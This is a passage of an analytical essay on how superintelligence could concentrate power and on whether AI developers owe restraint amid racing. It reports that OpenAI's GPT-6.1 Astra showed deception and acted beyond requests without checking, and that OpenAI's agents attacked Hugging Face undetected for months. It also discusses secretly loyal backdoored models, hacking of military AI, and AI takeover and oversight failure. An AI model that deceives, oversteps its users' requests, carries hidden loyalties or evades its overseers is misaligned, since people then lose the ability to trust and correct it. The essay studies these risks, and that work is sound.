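Even the early steps are uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But when asked about the full automation of jobs, they didn't give a 50% chance until 2116. Those outcomes are nearly the same, so the gap mostly shows how much the answers depend on the wording. Both dates may be too late, given how often forecasters have underestimated AI. The second step also needs chips and electricity. Until robots run the chip factories and power stations,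 an AI company depends on the people who run them, and those people could refuse to supply it.

### How a small lead could become a large one

When AI progress speeds up, a rival can fall far behind without slowing down. As a made-up example, suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's (2^0.5). If automated research makes capability double every month, they are 64 times as capable (2⁶). Hadshar thinks a developer with a large enough lead might be able to entrench it.

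METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the feedback has begun. At that pace, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead used to. This is still far below a factor of 64, and the feedback could weaken as the easy improvements run out. Rivals can also reduce the lead by copying published methods, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its models.

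*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicts that other companies and eventually open models will match those abilities, because AI has always spread quickly. That is a good reason to doubt that one company will stay ahead for long. But AI has spread partly because companies sell it, and a company about to gain a decisive advantage might keep its best system to itself. The post also argues that the spread of AI makes a coup easier in some respects, because a smaller group could disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment.

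Carvalho fears that a few AI companies could dominate the world economy, but says this depends on their "moat", meaning how hard it is for others to catch up. Competition would prevent that dominance, but not his second fear, which does not depend on a moat. Throughout history, people with money have needed people who work, and he thinks AI and robots could end that dependence. This could happen even with twenty competing AI companies, which might keep prices low for their customers but would not need a workforce.

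### Seizing power by force

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar examine how a few people could use AI to seize a state. Soldiers have sometimes ended coups by refusing orders, but an automated army might not refuse. 80,000 Hours describes three ways of gaining control of one:

- **Open loyalty.** Engineers train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law, so the head of state can order it to keep him in office.
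- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company trains a model to behave normally while serving that person's interests. The model then helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, until some of them are running weapons.
- **Hacking.** A company or country with far better cyber capabilities takes over another's military systems, or disables them.

The plotters might not need a large force. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. A group with very capable AI might be better at persuading or confusing everyone else. Hadshar also considers a developer so far ahead that it could win by strategy and persuasion alone, or by secretly building an army, but she acknowledges this sounds like science fiction.

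Both examples come from countries with weak institutions, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. An automated coup also requires a government to first give machines control of lethal force. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but those objectives were basic and easy to detect. Plotters who suspected their AI was misaligned would also hesitate to arm it, in case it turned on them.

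A government can send police into a data centre long before the company that owns it could raise an army. This makes a coup by a company less likely, but it doesn't protect citizens from officials, who may end up controlling the same machines. Secret loyalties in an AI would be hardest to find if one developer were well ahead, because nobody else would have an AI good enough to examine its models. The danger of a coup therefore depends heavily on the size of the lead and on whether outside auditors get access before it grows large.

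### Losing leverage without a coup

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described how Americans might lose power while keeping their elections. In this scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates, relying on AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the best handouts, and they are getting richer. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people read.

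Superintelligence could concentrate power mainly through its economic effects. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A government that taxes those workers has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have a stronger reason to please the companies. Carvalho expects that elites in this position would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, and might undo reforms such as public education. He adds that AI companies could put pressure on a whole country by cutting off its access to critical software, much as workers do with a national strike. People competing with AI might also put less effort into learning skills, which would further weaken their bargaining power.

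People may not notice power concentrating, because they would increasingly depend on AI to understand the world. In a story Hadshar invents, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger between the two companies that made the advisers, and the advisers argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Careless training could produce this bias without anyone intending it. Hadshar considers this the least studied part of the problem. People might distrust what an AI says about its maker, but she replies that events may move too fast for anyone to follow without AI.

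Growth could also shift power between countries. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while the others grew by 3 per cent, it would have about 99 per cent after 25 years. Such a gap would be hard to sustain. According to Hadshar, a country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to start with more than half of world output, forgo some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

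Two comparisons suggest that people can lose economic leverage without losing political power. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but they vote, so governments are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and remains answerable to its citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and many governments that had oil money before they had strong parliaments have felt little need to consult their citizens. The comparisons are therefore mainly reassuring for countries that already have good institutions. The pension comparison is also weakened by the fact that workers expect to retire one day, whereas the owners of AI would not expect to become unemployed.

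Carvalho describes his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. In a mature democracy, a gradual takeover by people seems more plausible than a coup because nobody has to break the law. It also leaves more time to respond. Nearly everyone would lose by it, including most people who are powerful now, and voters could tax the companies or break them up while their votes still have an effect.

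### If the machines take over instead

An AI might not obey people and could end up in power itself. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales assumes that AI systems gain a great deal of power and asks whether people would then have to lose theirs. He distinguishes *power-to*, the ability to do things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do her patients. An AI with a great deal of power-to therefore need not leave people with less.

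Bales identifies three forms of disempowerment. *Domination*, as he uses the term, is illegitimate power over people that AI actually exercises. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to make a good life, for example because people can no longer get food or form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. People could suffer one without the others. If AI systems left us the Earth and built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, most people might live well but have no say in nearly everything that happened.

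AI systems might seek power over people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that these motives apply only to systems in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to subdue people but not so strong that they would gain nothing from human labour and have nothing to fear from human resistance. Even within the zone, trading with people might take fewer resources and be safer than fighting them. An extremely strong system could still ruin people by taking the resources they need, but Bales thinks this is likely only if its goals are so large that more resources would always help it achieve them. He calls the existing arguments for such extreme assumptions speculative, and is sceptical about takeover.

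His distinctions also help to identify what people would lose if humans owned the superintelligence. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would not disenfranchise *humanity* in Bales's sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation. But everyone outside the dictator's circle would have as little influence as they would if a machine ruled. The remaining difference is that a human ruler probably cares about at least some other people, and needs a habitable planet.

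### Suppose the owner rules well

If the modest team in the secret laboratory took control of the world and governed kindly, there would be a serious case for its rule based on the results. With no competitors, the team would have no commercial reason to neglect safety. Great powers would no longer fight one another, and nobody else would be able to engineer a plague. Most people could be better off materially than the richest are today. Hadshar adds that autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power, so a ruler who could never lose it would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. The team might even have taken power reluctantly, to end a reckless race.

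Someone who values political rights only for their effects could accept this arrangement if the team could guarantee people's welfare for ever, but nothing makes that guarantee credible. A ruler with no reason to fear the public would not need to keep pleasing it, and might stop protecting people's welfare whenever that became inconvenient. People willing to seize power may be more selfish or cruel than most. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, when nobody in the country could check them. The hope of becoming sole ruler could also make the race to build superintelligence more dangerous before anyone won it.

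Even a ruler who stayed kind would make mistakes. Hadshar asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or Victorians becoming permanent policy. Many decent Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery, so good intentions would not have been enough to end it. A ruler might use a superintelligence to think harder about ethics, but would still start from a narrow range of experience. People elsewhere also could not show that the ruler was wrong by trying out other ways of living.

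Past tyrannies have ended for reasons that might no longer apply. Foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind rivals that organised their societies differently, but a world government would have no rivals. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little against an automated economy and army. Dictators die, but a government run by AI could keep following its founder's values after the founder's death. Hadshar also suggests that AI might let several powerful states make agreements that none of them could ever break, so a division of the world between dictators might be permanent too. It isn't clear that any of this is technically possible. If it is, a small moral error could affect everyone born afterwards, which is a strong objection to concentrating power even for someone who cares only about results.

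Pettit's objection to domination would apply even if the ruler made no mistakes. A person who has enough to eat may reasonably think domination matters less than hunger. But being dominated still gives her a complaint that better results cannot resolve, because the team controlling the superintelligence could give her every material comfort and still owe her a say.

A benevolent ruler could meet both objections by letting courts and voters overrule him, and would then no longer have the unchecked power that needed justifying. He might reply that giving up control too early would let someone worse take over. In a real emergency, that could justify holding power temporarily. Cincinnatus, for example, became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. It would not justify keeping power permanently, and a ruler who alone decides when the emergency is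 over may never declare it over.

### A government that nobody could assess

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow uses Pettit's argument to reject replacing human rulers with a superintelligence. He argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Morgan Luck replies in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* that loss of freedom need not make domination bad if the agent is the right kind, one that gives people as much freedom as possible while keeping enough power to interfere for good reasons. Luck compares such an agent to God. It would be hard to know whether a given AI was the right kind, because much of the evidence would come from the AI itself.

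*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, by Tony Rost, argues that theories of government assume rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds. Rost tests what happens without that assumption, using a case favourable to the AI. The superintelligence tries to do its job, its constitution limits it to certain tasks, people may override or dissolve it, and it needs regular reauthorisation. He assesses this case on six dimensions, each of which he first applies to an existing institution.

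| Dimension | What people must be able to do | Existing example | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Judge the reasons for its decisions | A secret algorithm that advised American judges on sentences | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Make it explain itself, and impose penalties | Central banks | Fails now; better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | Correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved; better technology might help |
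| Non-domination | Contest and control what it does | The European Commission | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Keep it to tasks that lower levels of government can't do | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure; better design might help |
| Resilience | Cope if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure; better design might help |

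Rost calls a failure structural if it would remain however engineers built the system. Subsidiarity fails because the limits on the AI's tasks would weaken over time. Legislatures would give it more work because it did the first tasks so well, it would step in during crises, and it could show that problems outside its remit affected those inside it. Resilience fails because everyone would depend on one system. These two problems are familiar, and independent reviewers or several superintelligences checking one another might solve them.

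The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair. When a human institution dominates people, they can reform it or replace its officials, but here the domination comes from the difference in ability. Rost's discussion of legitimacy separates reasoning that is merely hidden from reasoning that no human could follow. The sentencing algorithm's reasoning was hidden because its maker claimed it as a trade secret, so disclosure would solve the problem. Disclosing a superintelligence's reasoning might not help, because people might be unable to follow it.

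Citizens could instead judge a superintelligence by its record, as Raz's account of authority would allow. But the system might understand the measures of success better than they did, and could influence those measures. A legislature can question the governor of even a secretive central bank and appoint someone else. With a superintelligence, the usual checks would fail together, because they all rely on overseers who can tell whether it is doing well.

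An obvious objection is that Rost defines superintelligence as beyond human understanding and then fails it for being hard to understand. He answers that his tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't reject everything by design. That shows the tests are reasonable for human government, but not that a very different kind of ruler has to pass them. A superintelligence might also be able to explain some of its policies in a way that people could check, just as a mathematician can follow a proof she could never have discovered. Rost suggests limiting any such system to areas where people can judge the outcomes, which seems sensible and would rule out letting the system decide what people ought to value.

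### Aligned to whom?

An aligned superintelligence pursues somebody's goals, so someone has to decide whose. *Aligned to whom?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, calls the question moot for now because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goals. It compares superintelligence to "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", and argues that debating the best goals distracts from stopping a project that would kill everyone. It adds that the debate may even be dangerous, because people who believe the winner gets to choose the world's values have a reason to race.

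They are right that people who disagree about values can still agree that they don't want to die. But their reply persuades only those who share their view that alignment is nowhere near solved. A developer who expects to solve it has to choose a goal before finding out whether one can be instilled, and by then it may be too late for anyone else to object. Leo's complaint about who chooses the values already applies to that developer.

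If alignment eventually works, Yudkowsky and Soares favour *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act where those wishes converge and look for shared principles where they do not. They would include every living human, mainly because that is the easiest starting point for people to agree on. Animals and future generations would count through the concern living people have for them, or would have on reflection.

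This is much fairer than serving whoever owns the machine, and it would give rivals less reason to race. But somebody still has to specify what "knowing more" means, and people might not recognise the result as their own wishes. If a woman objected to a policy, the AI could tell her that a wiser version of herself approves of it, and she would have no independent way to check.

Hadshar supports the more modest proposal of training AI systems to obey the law, so that they would refuse to help even their owners stage a coup. This would leave the choice of values with legislatures and courts, whose decisions people can read and try to change. But it would not stop a government that controls the legislature from making its own seizure of power legal, and it offers little guidance where countries' laws conflict.

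## Whether the duty of restraint holds when rivals will go ahead

Developers who admit that superintelligence is dangerous usually defend building it by saying that someone else will if they don't. In May 2015 Altman told Musk, in an email later disclosed in a lawsuit between them, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped to found OpenAI that December. Amodei, who later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, makes a similar argument about other countries. In September 2026 he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he added that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

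A single American law could stop both Google and OpenAI, so fear of Google is as good a reason to ask for a law as to start a competing company. China is a harder case because American law doesn't bind it.

### If I don't do it, someone else will

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He gave the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do such research, but says, correctly, that someone equally capable will take the job if he refuses. This is an argument from *replaceability*. Glover judged actions mainly by their consequences, so he could not simply answer that the work is wrong whoever does it. But he insisted on counting all the consequences, including the example a person sets for others.

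He also answered a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Suppose a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but the hundred villagers go just as hungry. Likewise, an AI company can't excuse itself by saying that it speeds up the race only slightly, if ten such companies together make it much faster.

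Altman and Amodei claim more than Glover's scientist, because they think whoever took their place would be worse. Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered work on chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, a more zealous man will get the job. Williams thought George's integrity could justify a refusal, since his deepest commitments are part of who he is and he has a special responsibility for what he himself does. Glover suspected that putting one's own moral purity first can be self-indulgent when other people suffer as a result. He seems right where lives are at stake. If a careful company really would save millions of people by building superintelligence, its founders' wish for a clear conscience would be a weak reason not to build it.

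Complicity is a better reason for refusing. No single bomber made a difference to the Dresden firestorm of 1945, but Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that every crew member shared responsibility for it, because each intentionally took part in a joint project. This argument applies well to engineers inside one company and less clearly to rival companies, which share research and staff but are trying to beat one another.

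The people at risk, however, will mainly want to know whether the careful company makes them safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if a careless company built it and a 10 per cent risk if a careful one did. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 30 to 20 per cent. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds ten percentage points to each figure, the overall risk is again 30 per cent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out.

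Amodei acknowledges this problem, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic makes up for it through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its good practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique (CA23, 2026), agrees that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI, and each became another fast competitor. Nobody can know how quickly AI would have developed without them, but this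 record makes it hard to assume that adding another careful company slows development.

The argument that someone will build superintelligence anyway also leaves out when they will build it. If the leading developer stops, that delays superintelligence by roughly the time its rivals need to catch up, provided they don't speed up. A careful company in the lead hopes to use that same time for safety work before it releases anything. According to CA23, Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. If that is right, stopping alone would gain little time, but having the careful company in front would also bring little benefit.

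### Two games

Game theory can show when a developer would race even though it expects to gain from joint restraint. In one example, two developers must each choose between racing and holding back without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| Developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
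| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

The *stag hunt* takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Here racing alone pays only 2, because the prize may kill its winner. Suppose the rival holds back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 3*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

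3*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > ½.

In a stag hunt, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, if *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* for racing and 3*p* for holding back, so racing is better whatever the rival does.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that everyone might be safer slowing down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That is true of a prisoner's dilemma, but also of an assurance game, in which each developer would rather have everybody stop than win alone. Which outcome a developer prefers depends largely on how dangerous it thinks winning would be. If, for example, a joint halt is worth 3, a safe victory 4 and a catastrophe −6, then racing alone at a risk *x* of catastrophe is worth 4(1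 − *x*) − 6*x*, or 4 − 10*x*. Once the risk passes 10 per cent, racing alone is worth less than a joint halt, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are made up, but they show how developers with the same values can be playing different games because they disagree about the danger. Money also matters, since Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to AI, so a chief executive may find victory very attractive and a joint halt very expensive.

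In a stag hunt, each developer prefers to hold back if the others do, but one that thinks the risk is negligible is enough to prevent joint restraint. It will race whatever the others do, and a worried rival that knows this will race too, because holding back alone would leave it worse off. Public calls for a joint slowdown do not show which companies think this way. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if its rivals held back, yet it also prefers joint restraint to joint racing and could sincerely make the same call. It would be better evidence if a company held back after confirming that its rivals were doing so.

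The games also need different remedies. Inspections may be enough in a stag hunt, because a developer that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would only show a developer when it could safely cheat. A penalty is also needed, and any penalty that lowers a racing developer's payoff by more than one unit makes holding back the better choice whatever its rival does.

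Some critics think the table overstates the payoffs from racing. They believe two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, so joining a rival's race leaves everyone worse off, including the company that joins. If a company's payoff were −1 when both raced and 2 when it raced alone, it would do better to hold back whatever the rival did.

A prisoner's dilemma between AI developers includes only the developers' payoffs. Two factories that pollute a river may be in the same kind of dilemma, since neither can afford to clean up alone, but the people who drink the water still have a complaint against both. The dilemma explains why a company races to build superintelligence and may make us blame it less. To justify racing, the company has to show that racing is better than holding back for the other people it affects.

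### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can also go wrong without being rivals. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or build a weapon. Most of the team think publication is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. When any member of a group can act alone, the group tends to act too often, even if all its members mean well.

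Suppose that building superintelligence would do one unit of harm, and that ten developers judge its value independently. Their estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of one unit. A developer builds if its own estimate comes out above zero, which takes an error of more than one standard deviation in the hopeful direction. The probability of that is about 16 per cent, so each developer has an 84 per cent chance of correctly refusing. The chance that at least one builds is

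1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 82 per cent.

The authors recommend that people in this position defer in some way to the group. In the example, if the developers voted and built only with a majority, the chance of building would fall from 82 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If they could not communicate, each could build only when the project looked beneficial by at least 1.1 units, which would bring the group's chance of building back to about 16 per cent.

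Real AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so their judgements are not independent. They probably tend to make the same mistakes, which would put the chance that at least one builds below 82 per cent. But people who start AI companies are likely to be more hopeful about AI than average, which would raise the chance. Replaceability makes the curse worse, because once one optimist has started building, the nine who had correctly refused can each say that someone will build it anyway. Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic judge would then decide.

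### The calls for joint restraint in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 signatures by its own count. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

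*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei among the signatories of a statement, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories wanted only the option of a pause. John Schulman, who also signed, wanted companies to start designing the necessary mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

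Amodei went further on 12 September with a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that others could verify its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

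Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators. Others in the industry resisted, and Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that some leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also argued that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because government regulation changes what companies gain by racing.

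In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, but he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. The White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks's suspicion is reasonable when the market leader is proposing the rules, but a waiting period would also restrict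 the leader most, because it has the strongest models to hold back.

The wait would probably not gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous, only slightly weaker model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent, and Lifland calls his figures highly uncertain.

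### "We will stop if the others stop"

Amodei wants the longer waiting period to apply to everyone, but for now Anthropic has promised only a 14-day version on its own. Häggström considers this morally backwards. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. The blogger Scott Alexander, the best-known opponent of this position, named it SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

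Alexander's first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. If neither happens, he does not want the careful companies to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons with war and nuclear weapons. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms alone, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

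Pace answers with a story in which Mexican drug cartels arm themselves to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. The story captures the citizens' lack of authority better than Alexander's comparisons do. Alexander's comparison with Ukraine also differs in that Ukraine's weapons do not threaten to kill everyone on both sides if they malfunction. But Pace assumes the government can stop both groups. If it can't, Alexander's case depends on the citizens' coup leaving Mexicans safer than the cartels' would.

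Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that any group can say it is on the good side and must therefore build first. If every group that believes this acts on it, they all accelerate. Chinese developers can make this argument about Americans as easily as Americans can make it about them. The objection is strong against a company that merely declares itself careful, but weaker against one that lets independent evaluators check the claim and publish their findings, because a careless company could not do that so easily.

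If every company promises to stop only when the others do, nobody stops. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company pause first, move its staff to safety research and existing products, and resume if the others do not follow. This could work well if the race is a stag hunt, where a rival that sees the company holding back would do better to hold back too. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race on and the company would have lost some time. Irving also denies that conditional promises are easier to obtain, since they require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies are not used to. Lifland similarly recommends that the United States pause first, try hard to reach a deal with China, and resume only if China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it safely can.

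Conditional restraint can succeed even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players meet repeatedly. Suppose that each developer holds back until the other cheats and then races for ever. Let *d* be the probability that there will be another round. Cheating pays 4 now and 1 in every later round, while holding back pays 3 each time, so holding back is better if

3/(1 − *d*) > 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so *d* > ⅓.

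A developer that might win outright next month has little reason to fear retaliation, because its rivals may never get the chance to retaliate. Promises to hold back that are enforced by the threat of retaliation are therefore most fragile just before superintelligence, when they matter most, and companies that want to rely on them should make them early.

Developers owe the duty of restraint to the people they endanger, not to one another, so a promise to stop only if rivals stop may not meet it. A factory owner cannot justify poisoning the people downstream by promising to stop when his competitor does. He needs a reason that concerns them, for example that his plant also filters out some of his competitor's poison. By the same standard, a developer may make its restraint depend on its rivals only if carrying on lowers the risk to everyone else, not because it wants to protect its market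 share. It should also take every precaution that does not depend on rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause may well fail and that somebody should prepare for that, but he thinks people need a very good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone. A company that meets this standard still imposes a risk that nobody has accepted, so it would have to make its case to the public and let the public decide.

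### Asilomar and the atomic bomb

Scientists have sometimes stopped first and asked others to follow. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter saying they would put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and asking colleagues around the world to do the same. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict containment rules, which became the basis for official American guidelines the next year.

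Asilomar shows that restraint can spread without a treaty. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months, public bodies funded most of the laboratories, and the biologists gave up some scientific priority rather than hundreds of billions of dollars. Genentech, the first company set up to exploit the technique, was not founded until 1976. Restraint on superintelligence would require a much longer halt by companies that already depend on the work. Asilomar is also a poor precedent for consent, since the scientists largely decided among themselves which risks the public would bear.

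In 1939 Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked physicists abroad to keep quiet about whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway, partly because related American findings had already reached the press, and the Americans then published theirs. One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, which fits the unilateralist's curse: the more people are able to act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will. The leaks also let Joliot-Curie argue that the results would come out even if he stayed silent. American and British physicists did keep their results secret from 1940, once war had made the danger obvious and editors and officials were helping to enforce the silence.

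Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they expected Germany to build a bomb first if they didn't. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned this, because his reason for working on the bomb was gone. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on those grounds. The others stayed because the war with Japan wasn't over and, in many cases, because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

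## How far AI developers have restrained themselves

Rotblat gave up a job when he left Los Alamos, and a company that holds back an AI model gives up revenue and may lose ground to its rivals. Holding back a model is therefore better evidence of a developer's restraint than any promise. OpenAI and Anthropic can both point to acts of restraint or candour in 2026, but in each case the company wrote the rule, decided whether it applied and kept the power to change it.

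### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

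OpenAI showed real restraint by giving up a launch after it looked for and found the kind of fault that worries people about unaligned systems. But it chose the standard and judged the result itself, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it is.

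OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks that summer, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). That pause came after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so it is weaker evidence of foresight. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the agents had been at work for months before anyone caught them. OpenAI had evidently trusted its test environment too much.

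### The Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team to work out whether its models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson told TNW that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. No one disputes that senior staff in several teams now share the work, but the Financial Times and OpenAI disagree on whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

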